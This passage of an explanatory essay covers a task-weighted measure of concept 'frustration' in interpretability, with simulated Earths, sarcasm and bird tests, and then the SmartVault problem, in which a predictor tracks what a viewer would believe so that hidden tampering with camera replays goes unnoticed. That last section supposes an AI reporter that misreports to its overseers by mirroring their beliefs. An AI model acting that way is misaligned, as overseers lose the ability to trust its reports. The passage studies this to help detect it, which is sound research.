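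Here *p* is the probability that an ordinary classifier gives to one of the task's two answers, and *g* shows how the classifier's output changes with each number in the activation. The average covers examples on which the classifier is unsure. For example, let q = (1, 5) and d = (2, −3), and suppose the classifier's answer depends only on the first number. The usual Euclidean product is 2 − 15 = −13, so the directions look opposed. The task-weighted product leaves out the second numbers and is proportional to 1 × 2, so it is positive.

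Parisini and colleagues simulated each kind of Earth 50 times. The task was to tell from a signal whether a treasure lay within a certain distance, using only the two polar distances as known concepts. Frustration was higher on the round Earth than on the flat one under the task-weighted measure (p = 0.0054), but the difference was not statistically significant under the Euclidean measure (p = 0.118). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference exists, so the second result does not rule out a difference.

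They also derived how much a missing concept can harm a model that uses only the known ones. For data with normally distributed concepts, the best possible accuracy is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / N).

T₁ is the useful signal in the known concepts, T₃ is the part of the missing concept's signal that can be recovered from them, and N is the unrecoverable part plus noise. T₂ is positive if the recoverable part reinforces the known signal and negative if it opposes that signal. With T₁ = 4, T₃ = 1 and N = 1, accuracy is 88.5% if T₂ is 1 but 83.3% if T₂ is −1. In 600 artificial datasets, concept bottleneck models were also less accurate under frustration, when the missing concept opposed the known ones, while unrestricted classifiers did about equally well whether it opposed or reinforced them.

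The language test used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both rise with emotional intensity. In the vision test, a model had to distinguish gulls from terns using white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. In both tests, the researchers first left out the third concept and then added it. Adding it reduced the frustration between the other two according to the task-weighted measure (p = 0.0488 in each test), but not according to the Euclidean one.

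The p-values for these results are just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Each result compares ten training runs that shared most of their data, so the real uncertainty is greater. The researchers already knew the missing concept and had chosen it because it formed a frustrated triple. They have shown that their measure responds when someone supplies the right concept, but not yet that it can help people find a concept they lacked. If the measure did flag an SAE feature, someone would still have to work out what the feature meant.

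The weighting that helped in these tests could hurt in the SmartVault. If the task is to predict viewers' answers, a variable for hidden tampering will get little weight, because hidden tampering doesn't change those answers.

### New concepts and old questions

Selecting concepts for how easily a student learns them makes sense for teaching chess, because a player benefits from each concept learned, even if AlphaZero has a thousand more. But for the vault's owner, failing to learn a single variable may be enough for a theft to go unnoticed, and this selection could discard that variable.

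People may learn a concept perfectly and still be unable to answer their original question. In the earlier example of a predictor with three variables, the diamond was in the room when *a* and *b* were equal. Someone who could recognise *a* and *b* in any scene would still have to discover this rule. The four labelled scenes would not be enough to identify it, because they fit *v*, which tracks what a viewer would believe, just as well. Recognising *a* and *b* would not show why their equality matters, but understanding what produces them might.

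New concepts help more directly when they let people label scenes that used to fool them. A viewer who has learned that replays cause a flicker can label the scene with the old recording "no". That one label rules out a reporter that reads only *v*, but not one that simulates the better-informed viewer.
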